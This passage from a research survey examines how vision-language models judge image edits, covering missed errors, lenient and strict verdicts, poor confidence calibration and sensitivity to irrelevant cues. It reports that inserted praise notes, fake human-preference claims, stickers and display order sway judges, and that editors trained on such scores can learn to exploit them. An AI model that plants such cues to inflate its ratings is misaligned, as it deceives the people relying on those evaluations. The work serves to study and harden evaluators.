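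The first row may overstate how often the judges detected errors. FOCUS also includes harmless changes that shouldn't affect the score. With the plain prompt, Gemini's score for generated images changed after 54% of the planted errors, but also after 45% of the harmless changes. Many of the score changes counted as detections could therefore be reactions to any change, or ordinary variation in the scores. Pairwise comparison was even more sensitive to harmless changes. When Gemini gave a separate verdict for each quality, only 14% of the harmless changes left its verdict unaffected.

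The judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Counting those cases as detections reduced the misses only slightly, so most of the missed errors were also absent from the explanations.

### What a low score can and cannot show

Researchers can test whether a judge uses an image by editing it so that the correct verdict reverses. Suppose a text says that a bar in a chart has a value of 40, but the chart shows 30. The judge should reject the text. If the researcher redraws the bar at 40 and leaves the text alone, the judge should now accept it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, define a score for this test:

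$$G = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is how often the verdict changes after such an edit, and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is how often it changes when the researcher re-encodes the image without altering its content. A judge that ignores images scores 0.

Their argument assumes that the judge forms a reading of the relevant detail, such as the bar's value. For a fixed text, the image may affect the verdict only through whether this reading matches the text. Any randomness in the judge must also be the same for both images. If the reading stays the same after the edit, the verdict then has to stay the same too. With $r$ as the share of edits that change the reading,

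$$G \le \Delta_{\text{flip}} \le r$$

Suppose a researcher edits 100 charts, and the judge reads the new value in 30 of them and the old value in the other 70. Its verdict then changes for those 30 charts. If re-encoding also changes the verdict for 5 charts, $G$ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. This score could come from a judge that mostly ignores the images or, equally, from one that reads charts well but didn't detect most of the edits.

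A second test can help tell these apart. The judge sees the unedited chart and scores two texts, one with the correct value and one with a false value. Let $D$ be how often it gives the correct text the higher score. Khanbayov and Kurban add two assumptions: the wording doesn't reveal which text is correct, and the judge never misreads the original chart as showing exactly the false value. $D$ is then the share of original charts that the judge reads correctly, and $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of edited charts that it reads correctly. The difference between the two is

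$$D - \Delta_{\text{flip}} = D - G - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

If $D$ is 0.80 in the example, the difference is 0.80 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.50. The judge reads 80 of the original charts correctly but only 30 of the edited ones.

The researchers ran both tests on nine judges and four datasets. Under these assumptions, a judge relying on the text alone should reach a $D$ of at most 0.50. In six of the 36 judge-dataset combinations, $D$ was above 0.50 but $G$ was below 0.20. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct text for all 22 map questions but had a $G$ of 0.

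The judges may still have seen the edits in these results. The "reading" is the value a judge's verdict relies on, so it also stays the same if the judge sees the change but its expectations override what it sees. Enlarging the chart edits did not reliably change more verdicts in three of the four judges tested. The map result has another possible explanation, because some judges' scores on that dataset changed, but not by enough to switch the verdict between yes and no.

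The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the accuracy of an edit judge, though Khanbayov and Kurban did not test edit judges. Suppose a test set pairs each of 100 successful edits with an unchanged copy of the source image that an editor returned as its result. If the judge can't distinguish the edit from the copy, it gives both the same verdict, and one verdict is wrong. If this happens for 40 of the 100 pairs, the judge can be right about at most 160 of the 200 images, so its balanced accuracy can't exceed 80%, however well it reasons.

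### What cropping and higher resolution add

Higher resolution can improve accuracy a lot when the question is about a small detail. On V*, a benchmark of such questions, the three models Ge and colleagues tested answered 48–59% of questions correctly when they received a seventeenth of the pixels. At full resolution, the two Qwen models among them reached 79–84%.

Adding a close-up of the correct region brought accuracy to 91–95% at every resolution. Even at full resolution, where the close-up contained no new pixels, it raised the Qwen models' accuracy by 11–15 percentage points. Enlarging objects kept helping until they were 6–12 times as wide and high as in the first image. For text, the benefit levelled off by about four times, and larger enlargements lowered accuracy. The researchers supplied the correct region, so a judge that has to find it would probably gain less.

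Higher-resolution images don't help every judge. *ReasonEdit* (2026) describes an edit judge trained on images of at most 262,144 pixels, the equivalent of 512 × 512. Giving it larger images after training slightly lowered its accuracy because they differed from its training images.

*EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much edit judges improve when given a package of extra evidence that includes close-ups of the edited region, a map of what changed, measurements of colour and geometry, and the results of automatic checks. The judge had to pick a usable edit from two to four candidates, which five professional retouchers had assessed. The evidence raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 73.6% to 81.3%, and seven VLMs gained between 6.3 and 9.3 points.

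Close-ups may account for little of this improvement. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose most on image enhancement, from 37% to 80%, and on changes to light and colour, from 47% to 64%. Measurements are likely to help most with these two kinds of edit. Its accuracy on edits to the picture's content fell from 87.1% to 86.4%.

It is also safer to show the judge a close-up along with the full image than in place of it. Ge and colleagues' models kept the full image. EdiVal-Agent's weak results on changes of material may come from judging a crop alone.

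## Failed edits accepted and good edits rejected

A judge that cannot make out a change still has to give a verdict, and the wording of the instruction can lead it to accept the edit. If the instruction was to remove a lamp, the judge may report that the lamp is gone without having found where it stood. Some recent judges make the opposite error and reject many edits that people consider good.

### Reporting the requested change as done

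The most direct evidence of false acceptance comes from yes/no questions that Yosef and colleagues asked models from 2024 and early 2025. Most models recognised 0% to 30% of the inaccurate edits. Qwen2.5-VL recognised 39% and GPT-4o 47%, so even the best model accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits. About a tenth of the 783 edits were judged inaccurate by majority vote, so these percentages are based on about 80 edits.

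The prompt may have contributed. It introduced the pictures as the before and after images of an edit, quoted the instruction twice, and asked whether the editor had carried it out accurately, without mentioning that an editor might change nothing. VIEScore's editing prompt, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reprints, includes a warning that the two images may look identical because the edit failed. Another precaution is to have the judge describe the output first, as Alimohammadi and colleagues do. It is unclear how many false acceptances either precaution prevents.

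How often the 2024–25 models rejected good edits is also unclear, because the published figures are inconsistent. Gemini-1.5 scored 70.3% on the accuracy question and GPT-4o scored 67.8%. These look like balanced accuracies, since Yosef and colleagues compare GPT-4o's score on a neighbouring question with another method's balanced accuracy. But a judge that detects at most 30% of failures can't have a balanced accuracy above 65%. If the scores are raw accuracies instead, a judge that accepted every edit would have scored about 89%, higher than every model. GPT-4o would have rejected about 11% of the good edits if the scores are balanced accuracies, and about 30% if they are raw accuracies.

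Accuracy varied most on removals. GPT-4o scored 91% on them, while Gemini-1.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and InternVL3 did much worse, with accuracy gaps of up to 65%. If most removals succeeded, as most edits in the set did, false acceptances alone can't explain a gap that large. The weaker models must also have rejected many good removals, perhaps because they reported the removed object as still present, as Chen and colleagues suspect of Qwen2.5-VL. There were fewer than 60 removals, so the exact figures matter less than the large difference between models.

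The researchers then took 100 of the edits and had two other editors, UltraEdit and Google's Imagen 3, carry out the same instructions. The judges' scores on the accuracy question fell:

| Judge | Original edits | UltraEdit | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 52% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64% | 62% | 53% |
| InternVL3 | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 58% | 49% |
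| Share of edits that people called accurate | 85% | 52% | 62% |

If these are raw accuracies, a judge that tends to accept edits would score lower on the new editors because they failed more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a judge should do better on Imagen 3 than on UltraEdit, and all five did worse. The annotators found the fewest technical flaws in Imagen 3's edits, so its failures may have looked like competent edits and been harder to catch.

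Many failed edits visibly change the right part of the image. In *Beyond Plausibility*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven editors on 1,740 edits to graphics, charts, web pages and slides. They made each edit in the source code first, so they knew exactly what the result should look like and didn't need a VLM judge. Of the outputs that scored zero overall, 87% had measurably changed the target region without bringing it any closer to the requested result. A judge that checks only whether the region changed would accept these outputs. The benchmark requires exact colours and distances, though, and people would probably accept some of the failed edits.

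### High marks for impossible bodies

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MPIE-Bench*, found a similar leniency in a newer, harder task. Their 2,500 requests ask an editor to combine photos of separate people into one scene, usually with the people touching, as in a hug or a wrestling hold. Editors often fuse limbs, add hands or let one body pass through another. A VLM filled in a checklist about each result, and the researchers compared its scores with measurements of the bodies.

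For the measurements, an existing model reconstructs each person as a mesh, a 3D surface in the shape of a body. The anatomy score falls when the picture contains human-looking regions that no mesh accounts for, such as a third arm. The interaction score looks at each pair of bodies and keeps the worst pair. When the instruction calls for contact, it is

$$S = 0.45\,s_{\text{pen}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{prox}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{qual}}$$

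Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first is high when the bodies don't pass through each other, the second when their surfaces are close, and the third when the reconstruction separates the people cleanly. In a hypothetical hug where one person's arm goes through the other's chest, the parts might be 0.2, 1 and 0.8, giving a weighted score of 0.09 + 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.60. The same image could get full marks on a checklist that covers whether two people are hugging.

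These are the results for seven of the ten editors:

| Editor | Anatomy, checklist | Anatomy, mesh | Interaction, checklist | Interaction, mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| BAGEL | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
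| ACE++ | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The checklist gave almost every editor a score near the top of the scale for interaction. For anatomy, it rated GPT-Image-2 far above BAGEL, while the mesh score put GPT-Image-2 slightly below BAGEL. Either the VLM rated GPT-Image-2's anatomy too highly because its images looked polished, or the mesh score failed to detect a real difference.

The gap between 0.98 and 0.61 doesn't measure the judge's error, because the two scores use different scales. The mesh scores also depend on image size. Fitting every output into 1024 × 1024 pixels raised the range of interaction scores from 0.45–0.72 to 0.71–0.80.

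Comparing the VLM with people is more informative. Five raters filled in a ten-item checklist for 170 difficult results, and the researchers correlated their answers with the VLM's and with predictions from the meshes. The mesh predictions correlated better with the raters' answers on nine items, but the difference was statistically significant for only two (0.43 against 0.09 and 0.46 against 0.17). The VLM did much better on the remaining item, counting people (0.77 against 0.41). The meshes had an advantage because the researchers fitted their predictions to other human answers and gave the VLM no such training.

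Lin and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate. The closest figure comes from a separate set of 220 difficult results from open editors, 55% of which had at least one visible geometric error. Across the whole benchmark, the checklist scored those editors' interactions at 0.88 or higher on average. Some of these high scores may be correct as judgments of the interaction alone, since two people with fused arms can still be hugging. In those cases, the editor followed the instruction but failed on visual quality.

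### Judges that are stricter than people

Chan and Allen found the opposite tendency in their February 2026 benchmark of marketing and design edits. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority of five raters in about 80% of cases, but it was stricter than the raters and often failed edits over subtle changes they found acceptable. The seven editors passed 53% of the time on average, so if the check covered them equally, a judge that gave every edit the same verdict would have agreed with the raters only about half the time. The 80% agreement therefore reflects a real ability to tell good edits from failed ones, although the paper doesn't report how many of the disagreements were good edits rejected and how many were failed edits accepted.

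Whether these rejections are errors depends on how strict the standard is. An edit that slightly alters the background does break the instruction to keep everything else the same. The raters may have missed the change or not minded it. A company that wants usable pictures would agree with the raters, while one checking that a product label is unaltered might prefer the judge's verdict.

In one robotics project, the prompt made the judge too strict. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma et al., 2025) edited images from a robot's cameras to predict how the robot would cope with changes such as a new object near its table. The editor made four versions of each image, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether any of them matched the instruction and, if so, which was best.

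The editor's prompts were long. The one for adding a candle specified its size and position, called for exquisite rendering and consistent lighting, and required that the candle hide none of the objects on the mat. With the full prompt, the judge could become too strict and reject many acceptable edits, so the researchers gave it a shortened instruction instead. They don't report how many edits the judge rejected with each version. The full prompt likely had this effect because each extra requirement gives the judge another reason to reject an edit, as happened with CRIE-Agent's long lists of checks. With the shorter prompt, though, the judge may accept a candle that hides one of the objects on the mat, since the instruction no longer rules that out.

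A judge's acceptances and rejections can also be about equally reliable. In October 2026, *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* compared Kimi-K3's verdicts on 100 outputs it had accepted and 100 it had rejected with the majority verdict of several annotators. The majority overturned three verdicts in each group. The annotators had lenient instructions to ignore small differences in rendering or stroke width.

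Because the judge's own verdicts determined the sample, these figures show how often each verdict was right. They don't show what share of failed edits the judge would accept. If $A$ is the share of all outputs that it accepts, its false acceptance rate is

$$\frac{0.03A}{0.03A + 0.97(1 - A)}$$

The judge accepts 3% of failed edits if it accepts half of all outputs, but 22% if it accepts 90%, because there are then few failures and the wrongly accepted ones make up a larger share of them.

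### The same judge, stricter on one editor than another

The *VETO* study gives the most detailed comparison of human and model verdicts. It tests small alterations that people can add to their photos to make image editors fail. Ten people rated 9,000 outputs, with one rater per output, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the same outputs. An edit counted as a success only if it followed the instruction, made no important unrequested changes, preserved identities and had no major visual defects.

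The table shows the share of edits each judge accepted when the photos had no protection, as is usual for an edit judge. FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit are the two editors, and each row is a set of instructions.

| Instructions | FLUX.2: Gemini | FLUX.2: people | FIBO-Edit: Gemini | FIBO-Edit: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 79% | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| EditBench | 70% | 66% | 71% | 80% |
| VetoBench, changes within the scene | 79% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
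| VetoBench, subject moved to a new scene | 83% | 89% | 49% | 59% |

Gemini was more lenient than people on two of the eight combinations and stricter on six. On FIBO-Edit, it was stricter than people for every protection method. A difference of 19 percentage points means the verdicts differed on at least 19% of the edits. Part of the difference may come from the written descriptions of the original scene and the intended result, which Gemini received and the raters did not.

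Five people also rated 300 of the VetoBench outputs, and Gemini matched the majority on 87.0% of them. That figure somewhat overstates Gemini's reliability, because four fifths of the outputs came from protected photos and many were obvious failures. On unprotected photos, Gemini matched the majority on 70% of FLUX.2's edits and 80% of FIBO-Edit's.

For the 30 unprotected FLUX.2 edits, only one set of counts fits the published agreement rates and kappas of both judges in the study, given that people accepted 89% of such edits in the larger comparison. In that set, the majority accepted 27 of the 30 edits. Gemini rejected eight of those 27 and accepted one of the other three, so eight of its nine errors on these ordinary edits by a strong editor were false rejections.

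The second judge, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, made the opposite error and accepted failed edits. Its kappa was 0 on the FIBO-Edit outputs that the study's own method protected. Since raters agreed almost unanimously on these outputs, the majority must have rejected all of them. Qwen accepted 11 of the 28 it judged, while Gemini disagreed with the majority on only two of 30.

### One overall question or four separate ones

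The same study tested whether it helps to ask about each kind of failure separately. The joint prompt listed the four conditions, told the judge that partial fulfilment counts as failure, and asked for one answer. The alternative used four calls, each with a yes/no question about one kind of failure. An edit passed only if the judge found none of the four.

| Judge | One question | Four questions |
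|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.0% (κ = 0.60) | 88.7% (κ = 0.59) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.9% (κ = 0.37) | 56.5% (κ = 0.22) |

Asking four separate questions, each about one kind of failure, made almost no difference to Gemini's agreement with people but greatly reduced Qwen's. Gemini accepted fewer edits under the separate questions, while Qwen accepted more, even though it had four chances to reject each one. The chance agreement implied by each kappa shows this. Because the majority rejected most of these outputs, chance agreement falls as a judge accepts more of them. It rose from about 68% to 72% for Gemini and fell from about 55% to 44% for Qwen. Qwen seems to have often found no fault when asked about one kind of failure at a time, even in edits it had rejected as a whole.

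The separate prompts also left out the descriptions of the original scene and the intended result. Qwen may have relied on those to notice that something was missing, so losing them, rather than the splitting itself, may have made it more lenient. Either way, a prompt that makes one model stricter can make another more lenient, so a developer who changes judges needs to check the prompt again.

### What moves the balance

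Much of the difference between lenient and strict results comes from the model used as the judge. In *CrossEdit* (2026), two models used the same rubric to score edited video clips with sound. Qwen3-Omni was considerably more lenient than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two ranked ten editing systems similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80.

Models also differ in which failures they notice. As a check on their bias tests, Huang and colleagues took finished edits and either blurred the edited region or changed part of it back towards the source image. Gemini 3.5 flagged the damage more often as they reverted more of the region. GPT-4o-mini noticed the blurring but rarely the reversion. A blurred patch looks wrong on its own, but a half-undone edit may look natural, and then a judge can detect it only by checking the image against the instruction.

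When the judge gives a score, the pass mark shifts errors from one side to the other. Suppose it scores 100 successful edits and 100 failed ones as follows:

| Score | Successful edits | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 or lower | 15 | 70 |

With a pass mark of 5, the judge rejects 40% of the successful edits and accepts 10% of the failed ones. With a pass mark of 4, it rejects 15% and accepts 30%. Its balanced accuracy hardly changes (75% and 77.5%), but it looks strict at 5 and lenient at 4. Chan and Allen used a fixed pass mark, so some of the strictness they observed could come from where they set it. A developer with human labels can choose the pass mark based on which error is worse for their application.

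A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of edit, as the removals showed. Xu and colleagues tested four automatic judges on several groups of edits and found that none was the most accurate on all of them. A single pass mark can therefore be too strict for one kind of edit and too lenient for another.

Better editors' failures are harder to see, which may explain the low scores on Imagen 3. Better editors also fail less often, so an accepted edit is more likely to be a success even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. If the editor succeeds 83% of the time, like the best one in Chan and Allen's benchmark, about 6% of accepted edits are failures. With their weakest editor, which succeeded 34% of the time, the share is 39%.

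### High scores and confidence

A judge's confidence in its verdict is separate from the score it gives the edit, so it can be 95% sure that an edit deserves a 1 out of 10. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) points out that a developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a human reviewer. This works only if the confident verdicts are right more often than the others.

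No published study appears to have measured whether judges' confidence tracks their accuracy on image edits. That 2025 paper studied judges of images generated from text. The other evidence also comes from tasks other than judging image edits, and it suggests that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on questions about images and compared the confidence it stated in words with an internal signal. The paper measured how often each was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On clean images, stated confidence scored 0.49, so it was no help in finding errors, while the internal signal scored 0.92.

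The usual measure of calibration did not show this difference because it compares average confidence with average accuracy. A model that always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time gets a perfect score, even though its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Larger models may state their confidence more informatively, but a low calibration error wouldn't prove it.

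The probabilities a judge assigns to its scores can also be unreliable. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that judges gave each score from 1 to 5 when grading answers to questions about photos, charts and other images. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its chosen score a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, but it matched the human score in only 32%. Only one person scored each answer, so some of the mismatch is due to human inconsistency, but hardly enough to justify the model's near-certainty.

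All three judges tested also gave scores too close to the middle of the scale. Answers that people rated 1 often received about a 3, and the best answers scored too low. If edit judges do the same, a pass mark near the middle would accept failed edits and a high one would reject good edits, and the judge would give near-certain scores in both cases.

The probabilities still contained some information. Kumar and colleagues used answers with known human scores to estimate how far off each judge tends to be, then turned each new score into a range that should contain the human score 90% of the time. Gemini's ranges were the narrowest of the three even though its probabilities were the most extreme, because the small probabilities it gave to other scores helped to predict its errors. But the ranges averaged 2.85 points on a scale that spans four points, so most would include both passing and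 failing scores. On an image-captioning benchmark where several people had scored each caption, the same judge and method produced ranges 4.5 times narrower.

The same procedure would work for image edits if a few hundred of them had human scores. It would be most useful where people disagree. In the *VETO* study, two raters agreed on only 63% of FIBO-Edit's unprotected edits, and a confident yes or no from a judge doesn't show that the answer was disputable.

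## Irrelevant cues that change the verdict

Experimenters test a judge's invariance by changing something that doesn't affect the edit's quality, querying the judge again and measuring how much the verdict changes.

Passing such a test is not enough, because a judge that gives every edit a 7 passes it perfectly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore pair invariance ($S$) with sensitivity ($R$), adapting an idea that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2020 for testing language models:

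$$S = \Pr(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless change}) \qquad R = \Pr(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{change that matters})$$

The judge that always answers 7 has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0. Neither number limits the other, so $R$ can't be inferred from a high $S$. The paper measured both for seven judges of scientific claims in text. At an average $S$ of 0.945, $R$ was only 0.319.

Some VLMs also hardly change their scores either when an irrelevant image is added or when a relevant one is removed. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges that grade written answers, mostly about images. GPT-4.1 mini's scores barely moved when an unrelated image was added to a text-only question (a stability of 0.97 out of 1). But when a black image replaced the picture an answer was about, the model's scores fell by only 5% of the largest possible drop. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar stability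 of 0.95, but its scores fell by 91% of the largest possible drop when the picture was replaced.

### Harmless changes to a picture

A change that should not affect the verdict is harder to make in an image than in a prompt. A sticker can cover the object that the editor was supposed to add, and brightening the image can undo an edit that darkened the scene. In such cases, a lower score may be correct.

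Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Fooling the LVLM Judges*, 2025) added boxes, borders and text to images generated from text prompts, and found that judges' scores mostly rose. They did not check whether the additions changed the quality of the images. Huang and colleagues made this check central to EditJudgeBias, their October 2026 benchmark.

EditJudgeBias contains 1,196 edits from five existing benchmarks, which overlap so much that they amount to three independent collections. It adds 13 cues at four points in the judging process. One cue swaps the order in which the judge sees two edits. Two add a sentence to the prompt. Six alter the picture regardless of where the edit is, for example by raising the saturation or adding a black border. Four depend on the edited region, such as a red box around it or a sticker outside it.

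Three VLMs checked 110 images per cue. They compared each edit with and without the cue and reported whether the cue had changed the image quality, the preserved details, the meaning of the scene or how well the edit followed the instruction. To measure how often the VLMs raised false alarms, the researchers also gave them 780 "sham" images that had only been re-saved as high-quality JPEGs.

The researchers tested these checkers on the deliberately damaged edits from the previous section. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 88 of the 93 edits they had completely undone, but GPT-4o-mini detected only three, so its approval adds little evidence that an edit succeeded.

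People then judged, for 30 images per cue, whether the cue had changed how well the editor completed its task. They could answer "no", "slightly" or "yes", and only "yes" counted as damage. For five of the cues, the researchers mixed in sham images and hid which ones were shams. None of these five cues differed significantly from the sham.

One of these five, an inset showing an enlarged copy of the edited region in a corner of the picture, was still doubtful. Annotators answered "yes" for two of its 30 images and "slightly" for nine more, but gave neither answer for any sham image. Two of the three VLM checkers also flagged the inset more often than the sham. Huang and colleagues call it borderline, report it separately and leave it out of their totals.

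The human check has a limitation that also affects the other cues. Annotators had instructions to ignore stickers and captions and consider only whether the requested edit was still there. But a sticker is an unrequested change to the picture, so a judge that lowers its preservation rating because of one may be correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require people to rate both versions on the judges' scales. Until then, the ratings for instruction following are better evidence of bias than those for preservation or visual quality.

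### Telling a cue's effect from noise

A judge may rate the same edit differently on two occasions even when nothing has changed, so a cue has to move the ratings by more than that. For each cue, judge and kind of rating, Huang and colleagues compute the average size of the change,

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|J(x_i^{\text{cue}}) - J(x_i)\right|$$

where $J(x_i)$ is the judge's 1–10 rating of edit $i$. They compute the same average for two baselines: the sham images, and a repeated query on 200 unaltered edits. They then recompute each baseline on 2,000 random resamples of the edits and take the 20th percentile as the noise floor $F$. A cue exceeds the noise if

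$$I^{\text{low}} > \max\{F^{\text{sham}},\, F^{\text{repeat}}\}$$

where $I^{\text{low}}$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $I$. A sticker, for instance, changed Kimi K2.5's ratings of instruction following by 1.05 points on average, while that judge's two floors were 0.27 and 0.20.

$I$ measures the size of rating changes but not their direction. If a cue raises half of the ratings by a point and lowers the other half by a point, $I$ is 1 even though the average rating stays the same. The study therefore also reports the average shift with its sign, which can lead to a different conclusion. With the sticker, $I$ for Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings of instruction following was 1.48 points, below the model's sham floor of 1.75, but the ratings fell by 0.71 points on average.

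Gemini's sham floor is strangely high. Re-saving the image changed its ratings more than twice as much as making the colours 20% stronger, which changed the same ratings by only 0.82 points. The image content can hardly explain this, so something else probably differed between the two runs. It may have been the model version, since the researchers used a relay service that doesn't reveal which version answers. This makes the noise criterion hard to interpret for Gemini.

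### Which cues moved the scores

The five judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and the VIEScore prompt run on GPT-4o. Leaving out the inset, about half of the 55 combinations of cue and judge exceeded the noise for instruction following, 34 for visual quality and 32 for preservation. The table gives the lowest and highest average shift among the five judges, in points on the 1–10 scale:

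| Cue | Instruction following | Content preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Note that previous reviewers rated the edit very highly | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
| Name of the editor | −0.10 to +0.13 | −0.12 to +0.46 |
| 20% more saturation | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| 20% more brightness | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
| Warmer and sharper picture | +0.05 to +0.12 | −0.24 to +0.16 |
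| "Reference Image" watermark | −0.29 to +0.02 | −0.36 to +0.19 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Word from the instruction along the top edge | −0.67 to −0.17 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
| Caption repeating the instruction | 0.00 to +0.39 | −0.07 to +0.46 |
| Red box around the edited region | −0.39 to +0.03 | −0.86 to −0.11 |
| Unrelated sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.71 to −0.45 |
| Enlarged inset (borderline) | −0.85 to +0.27 | −1.98 to −0.02 |

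The note containing invented praise raised all three ratings from all five judges. This is the clearest case of bias in the scores, because the note doesn't change the picture. The sticker covers at most 4% of the frame, but it changed every judge's ratings more than any change to saturation, brightness or framing did. Both effects held for the third of edits that people had rated highest, so they don't depend on the edits being poor.

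A single printed word from the instruction lowered the scores, while a printed caption repeating the instruction raised GPT-4o's rating of instruction following by 0.39. Hwang and colleagues also found that writing the instruction on the image raised judges' scores, including GPT-4o's. In their study, boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average scores by 6% to 80%, depending on the kind of scene, whereas in EditJudgeBias a red box lowered the ratings of instruction following for every judge except GPT-4o. One likely reason for the difference is that an edit judge has the source image and can recognise the box as an addition. The two studies also used mostly different models.

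Two simple remedies did little. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to ignore superficial changes, a black border still raised its scores by 10.1%, compared with 10.4% without the warning. Huang and colleagues took the median of their five judges' standardised scores. This cancelled the effects of the editor's name and the caption, which had raised some judges' scores and lowered others', but not the effects of the praise or the sticker, which had shifted all five judges' scores in the same direction.

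These shifts can be large enough to reorder a leaderboard. When the researchers added the text overlay to one editor's outputs at a time, the top-ranked of 17 editors changed under all five judges. On a second benchmark with eight editors, none of the cues they tried changed the leader. The risk is greater when an editor trains on the scores, because it can learn to produce whatever raises them.

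### Effects on agreement with people

Huang and colleagues also measured whether the cues changed the Spearman correlation between judges and human raters. The correlation changed significantly in only 34 of 165 comparisons, and fell in 33 of those. The red box lowered it most consistently, by about 0.09 on average over two benchmarks.

The effect was much stronger when judges chose between two edits and the prompt claimed that 90% of human evaluators had preferred one of them. The judges' agreement with people rose by 4 to 26 percentage points when the claim named the edit that people had really preferred, and fell by 19 to 29 points when it named the other edit. A developer who puts earlier ratings in the prompt may therefore measure how well the judge repeats them.

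A judge's verdicts can change even when its agreement rate doesn't, as a study of a different task shows. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (September 2026) had 13 VLMs label how figuratively or literally a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was used in each of 200 sentences. The models saw the sentence alone, with an image of the correct reading, or with an image of the wrong one, and were told to ignore the image.

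Adding an image of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. A control that kept the image but deleted the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. When a judge gave different labels with the two images, the label moved towards the pictured meaning only 37% of the time, so the judges were not simply adopting the meaning shown.

Agreement with the human majority stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all three conditions because about as many labels became right as became wrong. A judge can therefore pass a check on overall agreement even when an irrelevant image changes a fifth of its individual answers. Both images were related to the phrase, so the study didn't test whether a completely unrelated picture would have the same effect. It also didn't measure how often edit judges react this way.

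### Swapping the order of two edits

Display order is the cleanest cue to test, because swapping two edits changes neither the images nor the wording of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested it on 616 pairs. Qwen3.5-Plus reversed its choice in 60.9% of them after the swap, compared with 10.5% when it received the same query again. In a separate replication, Qwen3-VL-32B reversed 45.5% of its choices after a swap and 1.2% on repetition.

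An order effect can also inflate a benchmark score. The appendix of *EditReward* (2025) reports a small effect on pairs of edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.3% of the time when the better edit was always on the left and 50.2% when it was always on the right. The gaps are much wider in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which used pairs of images generated from text. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.7% of pairs in the benchmark's original order and 56.1% in the reverse order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91.7% and 61.5%. A gap that large can arise only if the preferred image is usually in the same position in the original order. The average of the two orders, 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the fairer figure.

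Assigning positions at random prevents this inflation and stops the order from favouring one editor, but it doesn't make any single verdict less dependent on the order.

How reliable a judge looks depends on whether the test measures invariance, agreement or stability:

| Judge | Average change from cues, in points | Average change in correlation with people | Same preference after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
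| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.027 (1st) | 80% (3rd) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.035 (2nd) | 35% (5th) |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 0.73 (3rd) | 0.062 (5th) | 69% (4th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 (4th) | 0.047 (4th) | 85% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.29 (5th) | 0.040 (3rd) | 90% (1st) |

The middle column shows how much the cues change a judge's agreement with people, not how high that agreement is. Huang and colleagues conclude that the three measures capture different properties. The results for Qwen3.5-Plus support this, since its scores are fairly steady but its choices between two edits depend mostly on their order. But the ranking in the first column partly reflects noise, because Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, which come last there, also gave the least repeatable scores when nothing had changed. Five judges are also too few to establish how the measures relate in general.

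### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to query the judge twice, once in each order, and to accept a winner only if it picks the same edit both times. This two-order rule comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark for judges of text. The table shows what it did in EditJudgeBias, where "right" means the share of decided pairs in which the judge chose the edit that people preferred:

| Judge | One order: undecided | One order: right | Both orders: undecided | Both orders: right |
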